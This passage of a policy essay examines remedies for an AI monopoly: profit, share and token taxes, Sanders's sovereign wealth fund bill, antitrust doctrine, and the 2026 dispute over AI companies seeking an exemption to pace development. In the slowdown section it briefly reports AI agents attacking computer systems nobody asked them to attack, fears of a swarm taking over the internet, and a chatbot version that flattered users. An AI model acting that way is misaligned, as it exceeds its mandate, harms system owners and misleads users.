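When AI first becomes worth using, the government couldn't fully compensate translators for their losses even if it taxed away all of the monopolist's profit. At that stage, the losses grow in proportion to AI's improvement, while profit grows roughly with the square of it. Ignoring constants, an improvement of 0.1 produces losses of 0.1 but profit of only 0.01. In one of the simulations, firms start to use AI when its productivity reaches 1, but profit doesn't cover the losses until productivity reaches about 5.9. Until then, the government would also have to tax the engineers. A tax on engineers alone would be enough at every point, because AI's productivity grows faster than the monopolist's mark-up.

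Jackson and Kanik find that the government can restore the competitive result either by capping the price of AI at the competitive level or by taxing the monopolist's profit at 100%. Any lower tax rate leaves output unchanged, for the same reason that the 50% tax left OpenAnthropic's price at $60.

With a 100% profit tax, the company keeps nothing however much it sells. Jackson and Kanik assume that it then produces as much as competing firms would, but nothing in the model makes it do so. In the worked example, OpenAnthropic would earn zero from selling 80 units, 40 units or none. The price cap depends less on this assumption. With a cap of $21, the company makes $1 on each unit, so it earns the most by selling all 79 units that customers will buy. With a 99% profit tax, by contrast, it still sells 40 units at $60.

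Partial taxation still helps workers. The revenue covers part of the translators' compensation, so the government can take less from the engineers. This leaves the engineers better off than under an untaxed monopoly but worse off than under competition, by a margin that grows as AI improves. Once the government compensates the translators, both groups do best under competition.

The model doesn't include the cost of inventing AI. A company that expected a 100% tax would have no financial reason to spend anything on research. Jackson and Kanik leave open whether a monopoly might speed up AI development enough to make up for the lost output.

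### Sanders's tax in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would have AI companies pay in shares instead of cash. Any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI would issue enough new shares for the government to own half the company. The bill's definition of AI covers data centres, chips, advanced robotics and large AI models. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate its AI business from them.

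Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also covers shares that a company issues later. For every new share it sold to an investor or gave to an employee, the company would have to give another to the government.

A new fund would hold the shares, and Congress could spend 5% of their average value each year on direct payments and on needs such as housing and healthcare. Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, according to The Center Square. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American. But the fund couldn't sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many of the companies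 don't make a profit.

The bill might not survive a court challenge. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders "may challenge its constitutionality". It doesn't give the grounds, but two seem likely. First, the US Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population (Ball, *The Federal Taxing Power*, 2024). If a court decided that Sanders's levy was a direct tax on property, each state's share of the tax would have to match its share of the population, which makes little sense for an industry based largely in California. The bill calls the levy an excise tax on AI activity, perhaps to avoid this. Second, shareholders could argue that the government was taking their property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment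 forbids.

The bill had no co-sponsors in late September, and Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### Token taxes, funds and voluntary stakes

Representative Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026 with two other Democrats. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as H.R. 10044 and describes it as a tax on "artificial intelligence token usage". *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a large AI company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is greater. Those rates would apply when unemployment is 5% or less, and they would rise with unemployment.

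A company that sells its tokens at their full value will always owe more under the 3% revenue tax than under the token tax. The token tax applies instead when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's revenue, as they might be if it gave its AI away with email or a search engine. In the worked example, a 3% revenue tax would raise the monopoly price by only about 30 cents and bring in $72. At these rates, the tax does little harm to customers and has little effect on the monopolist.

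The money would pay for jobs in fields such as construction and childcare. An open-weight model has no seller to tax, so the business running it would pay if it used the model to cut its workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a statement from Representative Casar's office. Somebody would have to decide why a business had adopted the model. This would be difficult if, for example, a publisher switched to an open-weight model so that it could edit the divorce book, and then didn't replace an editor who retired.

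Senator Mark Kelly's bill, from September, would finance an "AI Horizon Fund" through three taxes on the largest technology companies: on digital advertising, on AI use and on "excess profits". The government would start the fund with $30 billion, to be repaid over time, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The fund would train people for jobs that depend on human contact and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's wage for 26 weeks. It would take money from the companies but no voting shares. Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors either.

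President Trump has also discussed public stakes in AI companies, but voluntary ones. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) cites industry estimates that companies would donate stakes of 1% to 5% to something like the Public Wealth Fund that OpenAI proposed in April. The White House had released no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service.

There are many other options. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) mentions an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, and Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, sorts the possibilities by who would pay:

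| Group | Number | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | Operators, investors and cloud companies | Electricity tax |
| Chips | 2 | Data centre operators, importers and exporters | Chip tariff |
| Data | 3 | Model makers, platforms and data brokers | Tax on surveillance data |
| AI companies and products | 10 | AI companies and business users | Windfall profits tax |
| Automation | 4 | Employers | Layoff tax |
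| General reforms | 5 | Businesses, investors and heirs | Wealth tax |

Ramzanali doesn't recommend any of these taxes over the others. For a monopolist, the windfall profits tax comes closest to the profit tax in the worked example. Most of the data centre and chip taxes would also fall on any company that tried to compete with the monopolist.

A profit tax would also have raised little from the leading developers in 2026. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI weren't profitable, so they paid no federal corporate income tax. Several larger companies make huge profits but deduct most of them. He cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, Google's owner, and 1.4% for Amazon, compared with an official rate of 21%. Governments therefore have good reason to start with a tax on revenue or tokens, which are harder to hide than profits, even though such a tax is more wasteful.

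### Objections to taxing AI companies

Critics of Sanders's bill argue that it would discourage investment. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that it would deter innovation and hand China the lead in AI. A one-time tax on existing companies, like this one, can't discourage research they have already done, which is why economists have long liked such taxes in theory. But Korinek and Lockwood consider them impractical, because investors who have seen a government take half of a company once will expect it to happen again.

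Sanders's bill would also apply to companies that don't exist yet. Suppose investors could put $100 million into a new company and expect their shares to be worth $150 million. If they knew the government would take half once the company grew large enough, they would expect only $75 million and wouldn't invest. Unlike a cash-flow tax, the bill would give the government a share of the company's success without making it share the costs.

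The rule about later shares would make it expensive for companies to raise money. If a company worth $200 billion, half owned by the fund, sells $10 billion of new shares, it has to give the fund another $10 billion of shares. The company is then worth $210 billion, but the old shares are worth only $190 billion. The private owners' half of those has fallen from $100 billion to $95 billion, so raising $10 billion has cost them $5 billion. A company could borrow instead, but lenders are often reluctant to finance risky research.

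These costs matter for monopoly because they fall heavily on challengers. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* notes that the $200 million threshold would probably reach well beyond the leading firms. A start-up just below the threshold would lose half its shares if it grew past it. An established monopolist would also lose half its shares, but it could then fund research from its profits, while a challenger would have to keep selling shares.

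Other critics, including analysts quoted by The Center Square, expect Sanders's bill to drive AI firms offshore. The bill would treat some companies that move abroad as still American, for example when the old shareholders keep more than half of the stock. Customers and data centres are also harder to move than a head office. But someone could still start the next AI company in another country. A company can also avoid a profit tax without moving, by assigning its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. A tax on AI sold to American customers is harder to avoid this way, wherever the seller is.

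Valuation is the least serious of these problems for Sanders's plan, because the government would take half of the shares whatever they were worth. The fund would need a valuation only to work out its yearly spending, for which the bill uses market prices or, for private companies, recent transactions and appraisals. Valuation would be a serious problem for a wealth tax in cash. A government that demanded 2% of OpenAI's value would have to estimate that value, and nobody knows what it really is. For Sanders's plan, deciding where Google's AI business ends and its search business begins would be much harder than valuing the shares.

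### How a profit tax changes the cost of a norm

A monopolist that pays half its profit in tax is still the only supplier. If it refuses to serve the religious publisher, the publisher is harmed as much as before. A tax could change the company's behavior only by changing what its owner wants or can afford.

A profit tax might reduce the owner's political influence, but probably not by much. AI groups spent $79 million on the 2026 congressional races. A monopolist that made $100 billion a year and paid half of it in tax would still have $50 billion left each year, more than 600 times what those groups spent. The tax would also give the government a reason to protect the monopoly. In the worked example, a 50% profit tax raises $800 from a monopolist and nothing from competing firms, because competition eliminates the profit. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026)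 makes a related point about public shares. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, so the government gains if the company grows.

A profit tax may also make it cheaper for an owner to impose a norm. Without a tax, an owner with a share *s* of the profit π(*b*), who gets satisfaction worth v(*b*) from a norm of strength *b*, weighs that satisfaction against the lost profit. With a profit tax at rate *t*, the owner's total benefit becomes

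U = s·(1 − t)·π(b) + v(b).

A tax at rate *t* reduces the owner's cost of imposing the norm to (1 − *t*) of what it was. If a norm against Blorple costs the company $3 billion a year, an owner with a 15% share loses $450 million without a tax and $225 million with a 50% tax. An owner willing to pay up to $300 million a year to discourage Blorple would therefore impose the norm only with the tax. Taxpayers would cover $1.5 billion of the $3 billion through lost tax revenue.

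The owner can also make the norm stronger. Suppose again that a norm costs the company 3*b*² billion dollars a year and the owner values it at 0.6*b* billion. The owner's best choice is *b* = 0.1/(*s*(1 − *t*)), which gives the following results for a 15% share:

| Profit tax | Strength of norm (b) | Yearly cost to the company before tax | Lost tax revenue | Yearly cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
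| 0% | 0.67 | $1.3 billion | 0 | $0.20 billion |
| 21% | 0.84 | $2.1 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 50% | 1.33 | $5.3 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.40 billion |
| 75% | 2.67 | $21 billion | $16 billion | $0.80 billion |

This is an inference from the formula, and nobody has tested it on real companies. It assumes that the tax doesn't change how much the owner would pay to discourage Blorple, but people with less money usually spend less on everything. If a 50% tax also halved what the owner would pay, the two effects would cancel out and the norm would stay the same. That is possible but seems unlikely for somebody with $20 billion, who could lose half of it without giving up anything they care about.

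The effect of a profit tax also depends on the company's motive. A company may drop a subject because it fears a scandal, or apply one strict rule everywhere to save money. In both cases it is comparing two sums of money, and the tax reduces both equally, so it shouldn't change the decision. The tax gives a discount only to an owner who gives up profit for something other than money. If most owners follow their customers' tastes, as American newspaper owners seemed to, the discount won't matter much.

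A token tax gives the owner a smaller discount on turning customers away than a profit tax does. In the worked example, turning away one Blorple customer costs the company $40 without a tax, $35 with the $10 token tax, and about $31 with the 22% profit tax that raises the same revenue. The token tax is therefore slightly better for tolerance, but the difference is too small to justify charging customers $5 more per unit than under the profit tax.

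A 100% tax on profit is a cure for monopoly in Jackson and Kanik's model, but under such a tax the owner loses no money by imposing a norm, because the government would have taken any profit the owner gave up. The profit cap in Alchian and Kessel's argument has the same effect. A price cap would be a better way to get the competitive result, though the company could still refuse customers it disliked.

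### When the public's shares come with votes

Giving the public non-voting shares would affect the owner much as a profit tax would. If the company issued enough new shares to give the public half of it, the owner would lose half as much money by imposing a norm as before, the same as under a 50% tax.

Sanders's bill would give the government half of every class of stock, with voting rights. That would defeat arrangements such as the single share that gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of most votes. Read literally, the bill would make the company issue a second such share to the government. With half of the votes in every class, the government could block any shareholder decision that required a majority, and could pass one with the support of only a few other shareholders.

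A seven-member commission would cast these votes and choose directors for each company's board. Sanders told reporters that this would give Americans "the ability to prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives." Under the bill, the directors must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this costs the company money. The bill doesn't include free expression among these goals. A director who thought the divorce book was harmful to the public might argue that refusing it served public safety, and the bill would protect that director from shareholders who complained about lost sales.

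Two of the bill's rules are meant to keep the commission independent. The president could dismiss members only for misconduct or neglect, and no more than four of the seven could belong to one party. But the president would have to choose all seven from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. If one party held both posts and the presidency, it could fill four seats with its own members and influence who got the other three.

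The commission would also vote in every large AI company at once. In case 1, a customer with a Blorple project can go to a rival, but here the same seven people would have half the votes at the rival too. The bill forbids them to coordinate how companies compete. A court would have to decide whether that ban covers a shared rule on what models may output. If it doesn't, the commission could create the uniform industry that Calvet-Bademunt warned of, even without a monopoly.

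R Street objects that the bill would politicise the technology industry, and this seems right about speech. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese government's investments in AI companies often come with decision-making rights, and Chinese models already refuse to discuss subjects the government dislikes. But that censorship rests on law as well as ownership, and an American commission would answer to elected politicians and courts. Supporters of the bill could fairly add that a company's founders don't answer to voters.

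A public fund could give up its votes and only collect dividends, as Kelly's fund would collect taxes, but the public would then get money and no power over the company's rules. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss Universal Basic Capital, which would give shares in AI companies directly to individuals. With hundreds of millions of small shareholders, no commission could cast everyone's votes, but an owner with 15% might easily outvote the few small shareholders who voted.

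Sanders's commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months, so the publisher could find out how the government had voted on any resolution about what the model may refuse. But shareholders seldom vote on such rules. Staff usually write them, and they can change a hidden instruction in an afternoon.

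## What antitrust law can reach

A tax takes some of a monopolist's money but doesn't give its customers another company to buy from. Antitrust law could, because it lets courts block mergers, cancel contracts that shut out rivals and occasionally break up a company. But American courts use it against companies that gain or protect a monopoly unfairly. If OpenAnthropic simply built the best model and then refused to edit the divorce book, it probably wouldn't have broken antitrust law.

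### The three prohibitions

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, such as a promise between two bakers to charge the same price for bread. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal *per se*, meaning that the bakers can't defend themselves by showing that their price was reasonable. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement seriously harms competition before the defendants have to justify it. Stucke cites a 2021 opinion in which the Supreme Court found that courts had disposed of nearly all such cases over a 45-year period because the plaintiff failed to show this harm.

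Section 2 prohibits monopolising a market, but holding a monopoly or charging a monopoly price isn't illegal in itself. The company must also have done something to exclude its rivals. According to Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, that conduct must be capable of creating or prolonging monopoly power by impairing rivals' opportunities. It must also bring consumers no benefit, be unnecessary for any benefit it brings, or do harm out of proportion to that benefit. Courts tolerate a monopoly won with a better product because companies would compete less hard if they expected punishment for winning.

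Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The word "may" lets the government act before a monopoly exists. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs can also sue, and can recover three times what they lost.

### How the law applies to OpenAnthropic

| | Agreements | Monopolisation | Mergers |
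|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: many rivals | Illegal if rivals agree on a slant and this harms competition | Doesn't apply, because OpenAnthropic has no monopoly | A court could stop it buying important rivals |
| Case 2: technical lead | Illegal if it made deals that shut out rivals | Illegal only if it excluded rivals unfairly | A court could stop it buying the rivals that might catch up |
| Case 3: government licence | Asking for the licence is legal | Holding the licence is legal | Few rivals are left to buy |

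In case 1, OpenAnthropic may slant its model as much as it likes, so long as it decides to do so by itself. In case 2, the same is true even after its customers have lost their alternatives. Antitrust law would help most before OpenAnthropic's lead became permanent. A court could stop it from buying its two closest rivals or paying cloud companies not to rent them chips, but could not act if its models simply improved faster than anyone else's.

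Antitrust law mostly can't reach Case 3. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961, in a dispute between railways and truckers, that companies don't violate the Sherman Act by asking the government for a law, even if their aim is to shut out competitors. Congress can also create a monopoly by statute, since a later law can override the Sherman Act. The customer would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

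Merger law is also weaker after a crash, because courts may let a company buy a competitor that would otherwise fail if no less harmful buyer is available. Tom Wheeler had this situation in mind when he warned that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after an AI bust.

### Refusing to supply a rival

A company can normally choose its customers. The main exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about skiing in Aspen, Colorado. One company owned three of the town's four ski areas, and for years it had sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. The larger company then dropped the pass and wouldn't even sell the smaller one lift tickets to include in its own bundle. The smaller company lost much of its business. The Court upheld a verdict that the larger company had broken the law by giving up sales to hurt its rival.

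Judges have since narrowed the exception. In *FTC v. Facebook*, a federal court set three conditions, which Slawson applies to AI. The monopolist must once have dealt with the rival voluntarily, and presumably at a profit. It must still sell the product to similar customers. And it must have given up short-term profit for no conceivable reason except to exclude the rival. The FTC failed this test and then lost the rest of its case against Facebook's owner, Meta, at trial in November 2025.

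Slawson imagines that Microsoft comes to dominate cloud computing and stops renting computers to AI developers other than OpenAI, even though it could rent out its spare ones at a profit. A plaintiff should win that case easily. If Microsoft instead used the computers to make its own models much better, it would not have broken antitrust law. If its models improved only slightly, Slawson thinks Microsoft would probably still win, because even a small improvement is a conceivable reason for refusing to rent the computers out.

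By the same test, Google's refusal to supply OpenAI with search results looks legal, since Google had apparently never supplied OpenAI with them before. The religious publisher would have no case. It doesn't compete with OpenAnthropic, so OpenAnthropic's refusal to edit its book excludes nobody from the market for AI. An owner who gives up profit because he disapproves of divorce isn't trying to eliminate a rival, even if he is behaving badly.

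### Whether variety of speech counts as competition

Stucke reports that courts, agencies and politicians of both parties have moved away from the argument some lawyers made twenty years ago, that antitrust should deal with prices and leave the variety of news to broadcasting regulators. In 2008, for example, a federal court in West Virginia found that antitrust law covers editorial competition between newspapers that share a business operation.

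The best precedent is *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press (AP) is a cooperative through which newspapers share reports. In the 1940s its rules let members obstruct membership applications from their direct competitors, and barred members from passing AP news to outsiders. When the government sued, the AP replied that the case violated the freedom of the press. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the constitutional right to publish does not include a right to combine with others to keep competitors from publishing. The Court wanted "the widest possible dissemination of information from diverse and antagonistic sources". The AP had to change its rules, and the decision is still good law.

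Courts have also protected variety in speech without setting out to do so. In the Paramount case of 1948, the Supreme Court found that the big film studios had fixed ticket prices and forced cinemas to book films in bundles. Once the studios had to give up their cinemas, those cinemas could more easily show films that broke the Production Code, though the case wasn't about the Code. A judge ended the court orders in 2020, by which time the film business had changed greatly.

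In October 2022 a judge blocked Penguin Random House, the largest American book publisher, from buying its rival Simon & Schuster. She found that writers of likely bestsellers would have received smaller advances. The Justice Department said the merger would also have reduced "the breadth, depth, and diversity of our stories and ideas", but the case was based on writers' pay. Penguin Random House gave up the deal, and the investment firm KKR bought Simon & Schuster the following year.

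In July 2025 the Justice Department told a court that antitrust law protects "all dimensions of competition", including competition between viewpoints. It was commenting on a lawsuit it hadn't joined, in which Children's Health Defense, a group that opposes many vaccines, alleged that The Washington Post and other news organisations worked together to get rival viewpoints removed from online platforms. This was only the government's opinion, and a later administration could drop it. Officials might also apply it mainly to viewpoints they like. In February 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Apple about reports that its news app favoured left-wing outlets.

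The department's argument is convincing for agreements between companies. If four AI companies agree to refuse Blorple projects, a court only has to find that they have stopped competing to provide help with them, without deciding whether Blorple deserves it. If one company refuses on its own, a court would have to decide how much help with Blorple a good model should give, and antitrust law has no standard for that.

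Stucke accepts that a monopolist can lower editorial quality on its own without violating section 2. The only newspaper in a town, for example, can legally dismiss its reporters and print press releases. OpenAnthropic could likewise find fewer errors in Blorple manuscripts, or soften the divorce book in translation. Antitrust law would apply only if OpenAnthropic had gained or kept its monopoly illegally, and even then the court would mainly try to restore competition rather than improve the translation.

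### The Google search case

The Google search case shows what remedies a court might order when it does find an illegal monopoly. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken section 2 of the Sherman Act, largely by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their devices. In September 2025 he banned exclusive deals of this kind but let Google keep its Chrome browser and continue to pay for default positions. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some of its search index data.

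The government and the states had also asked Mehta to make Google let publishers stay in its search results while refusing to let it use their work for AI. A news site that wants to appear in the results must let Google use its articles in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the links. Readers who get their answer from the summary often don't visit the site. Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, sued Google in 2025 and said the summaries had cut traffic to its sites by more than a third. Mehta declined to order the change because no publisher had testified and he thought the issue fell outside the case.

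He held back partly because of AI, which he wrote had "changed the course of this case". He thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. The prospect of new competition gave him less reason to break Google up.

Stucke calls this reasoning "baffling", because Google's AI rivals need good search results to answer questions about recent events. Mehta had said he wanted to stop Google's dominance in search from carrying over to AI, but he didn't forbid Google from favouring its own AI model, retaliating against companies that complained, or evading his order.

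Anthropic and OpenAI have kept producing leading AI models without a leading search engine, so Mehta's decision looks better on this point than Stucke might have expected. But that doesn't help the publishers, and it doesn't show that the remedy worked, because both companies were already strong when Mehta ordered it.

In INET's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Stucke proposes requiring Google to give rival models access to its search index on fair and non-discriminatory terms. This would help those rivals compete, but it might add little variety, because they would all depend on Google's ranking.

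Stucke also complains that such cases take too long:

| Defendant | Case began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Paramount and other studios | 1938 | Supreme Court ruling in 1948 |
| IBM | 1969 | The government dropped the case in 1982 |
| AT&T | 1974 | Break-up in 1984 |
| Google (search) | 2020 | Remedies in 2025; both sides appealed in early 2026 |

The FTC had already investigated Google for years and closed the matter in 2013, against the advice of some of its staff. Stucke expects the appeals to take several more years. AI develops much faster than antitrust cases proceed. The government sued Google a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3, and the judge ordered remedies a month after GPT-5 came out. In case 2, OpenAnthropic could build an unassailable lead before an antitrust case against it reached trial.

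Stucke wants legislation that bans specific practices in advance, as the European Union's Digital Markets Act does, which would avoid long arguments about each company's market. Two bills in Congress would have done this. One would have made it presumptively illegal for a dominant platform to favour its own products. The other could have stopped Google from running both the leading search engine and an AI model that depends on it. Neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate, partly because the companies lobbied against them. Stucke now hopes the states will act.

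### When rivals compete for attention

Stucke thinks more competitors may not produce better speech if they all make money by holding people's attention. He cites a study of about 126,000 news stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, in which people were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones.

In a 2022 experiment, researchers gave 742 people a browser extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from some of them for six weeks. That group spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day. They also wrote fewer toxic posts, which suggests that the habit spreads. But they spent 22% more time on sites where the extension didn't work, such as Reddit. A platform that removes toxic posts may therefore lose some of its users' time, and the advertising money that goes with it, to its rivals. Another platform like TikTok would give users one more place to find the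 posts that the first platform had removed.

A monopoly would not necessarily do better. A monopolist that sells advertising also wants attention, though it would lose fewer users if it removed toxic posts. Stucke proposes regulating the business model, for example by limiting advertising based on personal data, and then using antitrust law to promote healthier competition.

His argument also applies less well to AI that people pay for. The religious publisher wants its manuscript back quickly, and a company that charges a flat monthly fee gains nothing from prolonging the conversation. A free chatbot that sells advertising would be closer to social media. A chatbot that competes by flattering its users might be too. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users, though OpenAI had not intended it to.

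### The dispute over slowing AI down

Section 1 also applies to competitors who say they want to cooperate for the public good. This became a practical problem for the leading AI companies in 2026. An early sign was a statement, described in The AI Daily Brief, signed by over 1,100 people, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

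On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI progress. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He said Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. He also wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He said such an agreement would need government support for legal reasons.

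Amodei suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, according to Huamani's (2026) account of the later lawsuit, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman said that OpenAI could begin without an exemption.

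President Trump quickly rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". On September 15, FTC chairman Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new rules and an antitrust exemption together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He thought the rules would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing companies cooperate.

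On September 18 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California, on behalf of everyone in the country who pays for these services. They argue that the companies agreed to keep progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", so that subscribers get less for their money. The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an exemption.

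The damages could be large. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month, and a court finds that the slowdown made each subscription worth 5% less. Subscribers would lose $240 million a year, and the companies would owe three times that, or $720 million.

The subscribers first have to prove an agreement. They could point to a 1939 Supreme Court case in which the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and asking each to set minimum ticket prices for other cinemas. The distributors went along with much of this, and the Court inferred an agreement among them, although nobody could prove that they had discussed it. Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies were more public than that letter. But the distributors had changed how they did business, and the subscribers may struggle to show that any AI company slowed down.

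Another group of ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of weakening OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but let other claims proceed, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

The companies also took their request to Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a "broad exemption", which seems to conflict with Amodei's "narrow waiver". By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies were trying to protect their position from competitors. Republican Senator Josh Hawley had said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

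*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation, including outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. If Congress set such a limit, companies could obey it without making an agreement with each other, so they would not need an antitrust exemption.

### For and against a safety exemption

A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that AI companies could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of antitrust law may deter them. An article in Lawfare applies this argument to a coordinated pause. It quotes a leading AI company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an offer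 is unlikely to achieve much if accepting it might be illegal.

Antitrust law is less of an obstacle when AI companies share ways to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, which does not obviously limit competition, than when they agree to release better models more slowly. Such an agreement limits competition directly and may be illegal even if the companies have good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and left that question to Congress.

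Opponents of an exemption can point to companies that have used safety as an excuse. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost narrowly. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld a plastic conduit manufacturer's antitrust verdict. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request a "ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) opposes letting the industry police itself. It allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

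A slowdown could also make a monopoly less likely. Case 2 depends on a company using its AI to build better AI, which Amodei wants to limit. If the leaders slowed down and the makers of open-weight models didn't, the gap between them would shrink. This would work only if smaller developers could afford to follow the new safety rules. Otherwise Ferguson would be right that the rules protect the leaders.

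The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed government guidance. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. One expert preferred guidance because officials can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. An article in Lawfare proposes that the agencies promise to judge honest safety research under the rule of reason.

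Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and research. It would not be enough for a slowdown, because a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing. On a slowdown, supporters of an exemption seem to be right about the law, and opponents seem to be right to distrust an arrangement that lets the companies set the terms. If Congress could agree on a speed limit, it would meet both concerns.

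### If competitors could agree on what models may say

An exemption for "safety" might cover rules about speech as well as the pace of development. AI companies count many of their speech rules as safety rules, including those on hate speech and misinformation.

Suppose four companies each expect to avoid $50 million a year in losses from bad publicity by refusing Blorple projects. A company that refused alone would lose $200 million in business to the others, so each keeps helping. If all four refuse, Blorple customers can't switch to a competitor, and each company loses only $10 million, from people who give up on AI altogether. Each is then $40 million better off. But any one of them could break the agreement and win the others' Blorple customers, so they need a way to enforce it. The Hollywood studios enforced their Production Code by agreeing to fine members that broke it.

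An antitrust suit over advertising also ended the American broadcasters' code, which covered both programmes and advertising. In 1979 the Justice Department sued the broadcasters' trade association over the code's limits on advertising, which it said kept advertising prices high. A judge found one of the limits illegal in 1982, and the association soon dropped the entire code, including its standards for programmes.

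With a broad exemption, nobody could have brought that case, and Blorple customers could lose their protection even in case 1.

The exemption could instead name the dangers it covers, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and AI that improves itself without supervision. It could require the companies to publish their agreements, and it could expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. Companies could then agree to refuse requests for nerve agent recipes without risking antitrust lawsuits, but the exemption wouldn't protect an agreement to refuse requests for books against divorce.

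Even without an exemption, section 1 doesn't prevent companies from independently adopting the same rules, because it prohibits only agreements. A company may lawfully copy a rival's published policy or respond to the same complaints. If all four companies separately decided that Blorple wasn't worth the trouble, the publisher of a Blorple book would be as badly off as if they had agreed to reject it, but couldn't sue them under section 1.

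## Direct regulation, and the risk that the state becomes the enforcer

An antitrust court can stop a company from shutting out its rivals, but it seldom tells the company how to treat its customers, as a regulator can. Governments have long set such rules for railways, telephone companies and power suppliers, whose customers often had no alternative. Narechania and Sitaraman propose similar rules for AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They want governments to adopt the rules before a monopoly forms, because lawsuits come years after the harm and deal with one company at a time.

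But a regulator that can make OpenAnthropic edit the divorce book may also be able to make it refuse to. The proposals differ a lot in how much of that power they give officials.

### A duty to serve everyone

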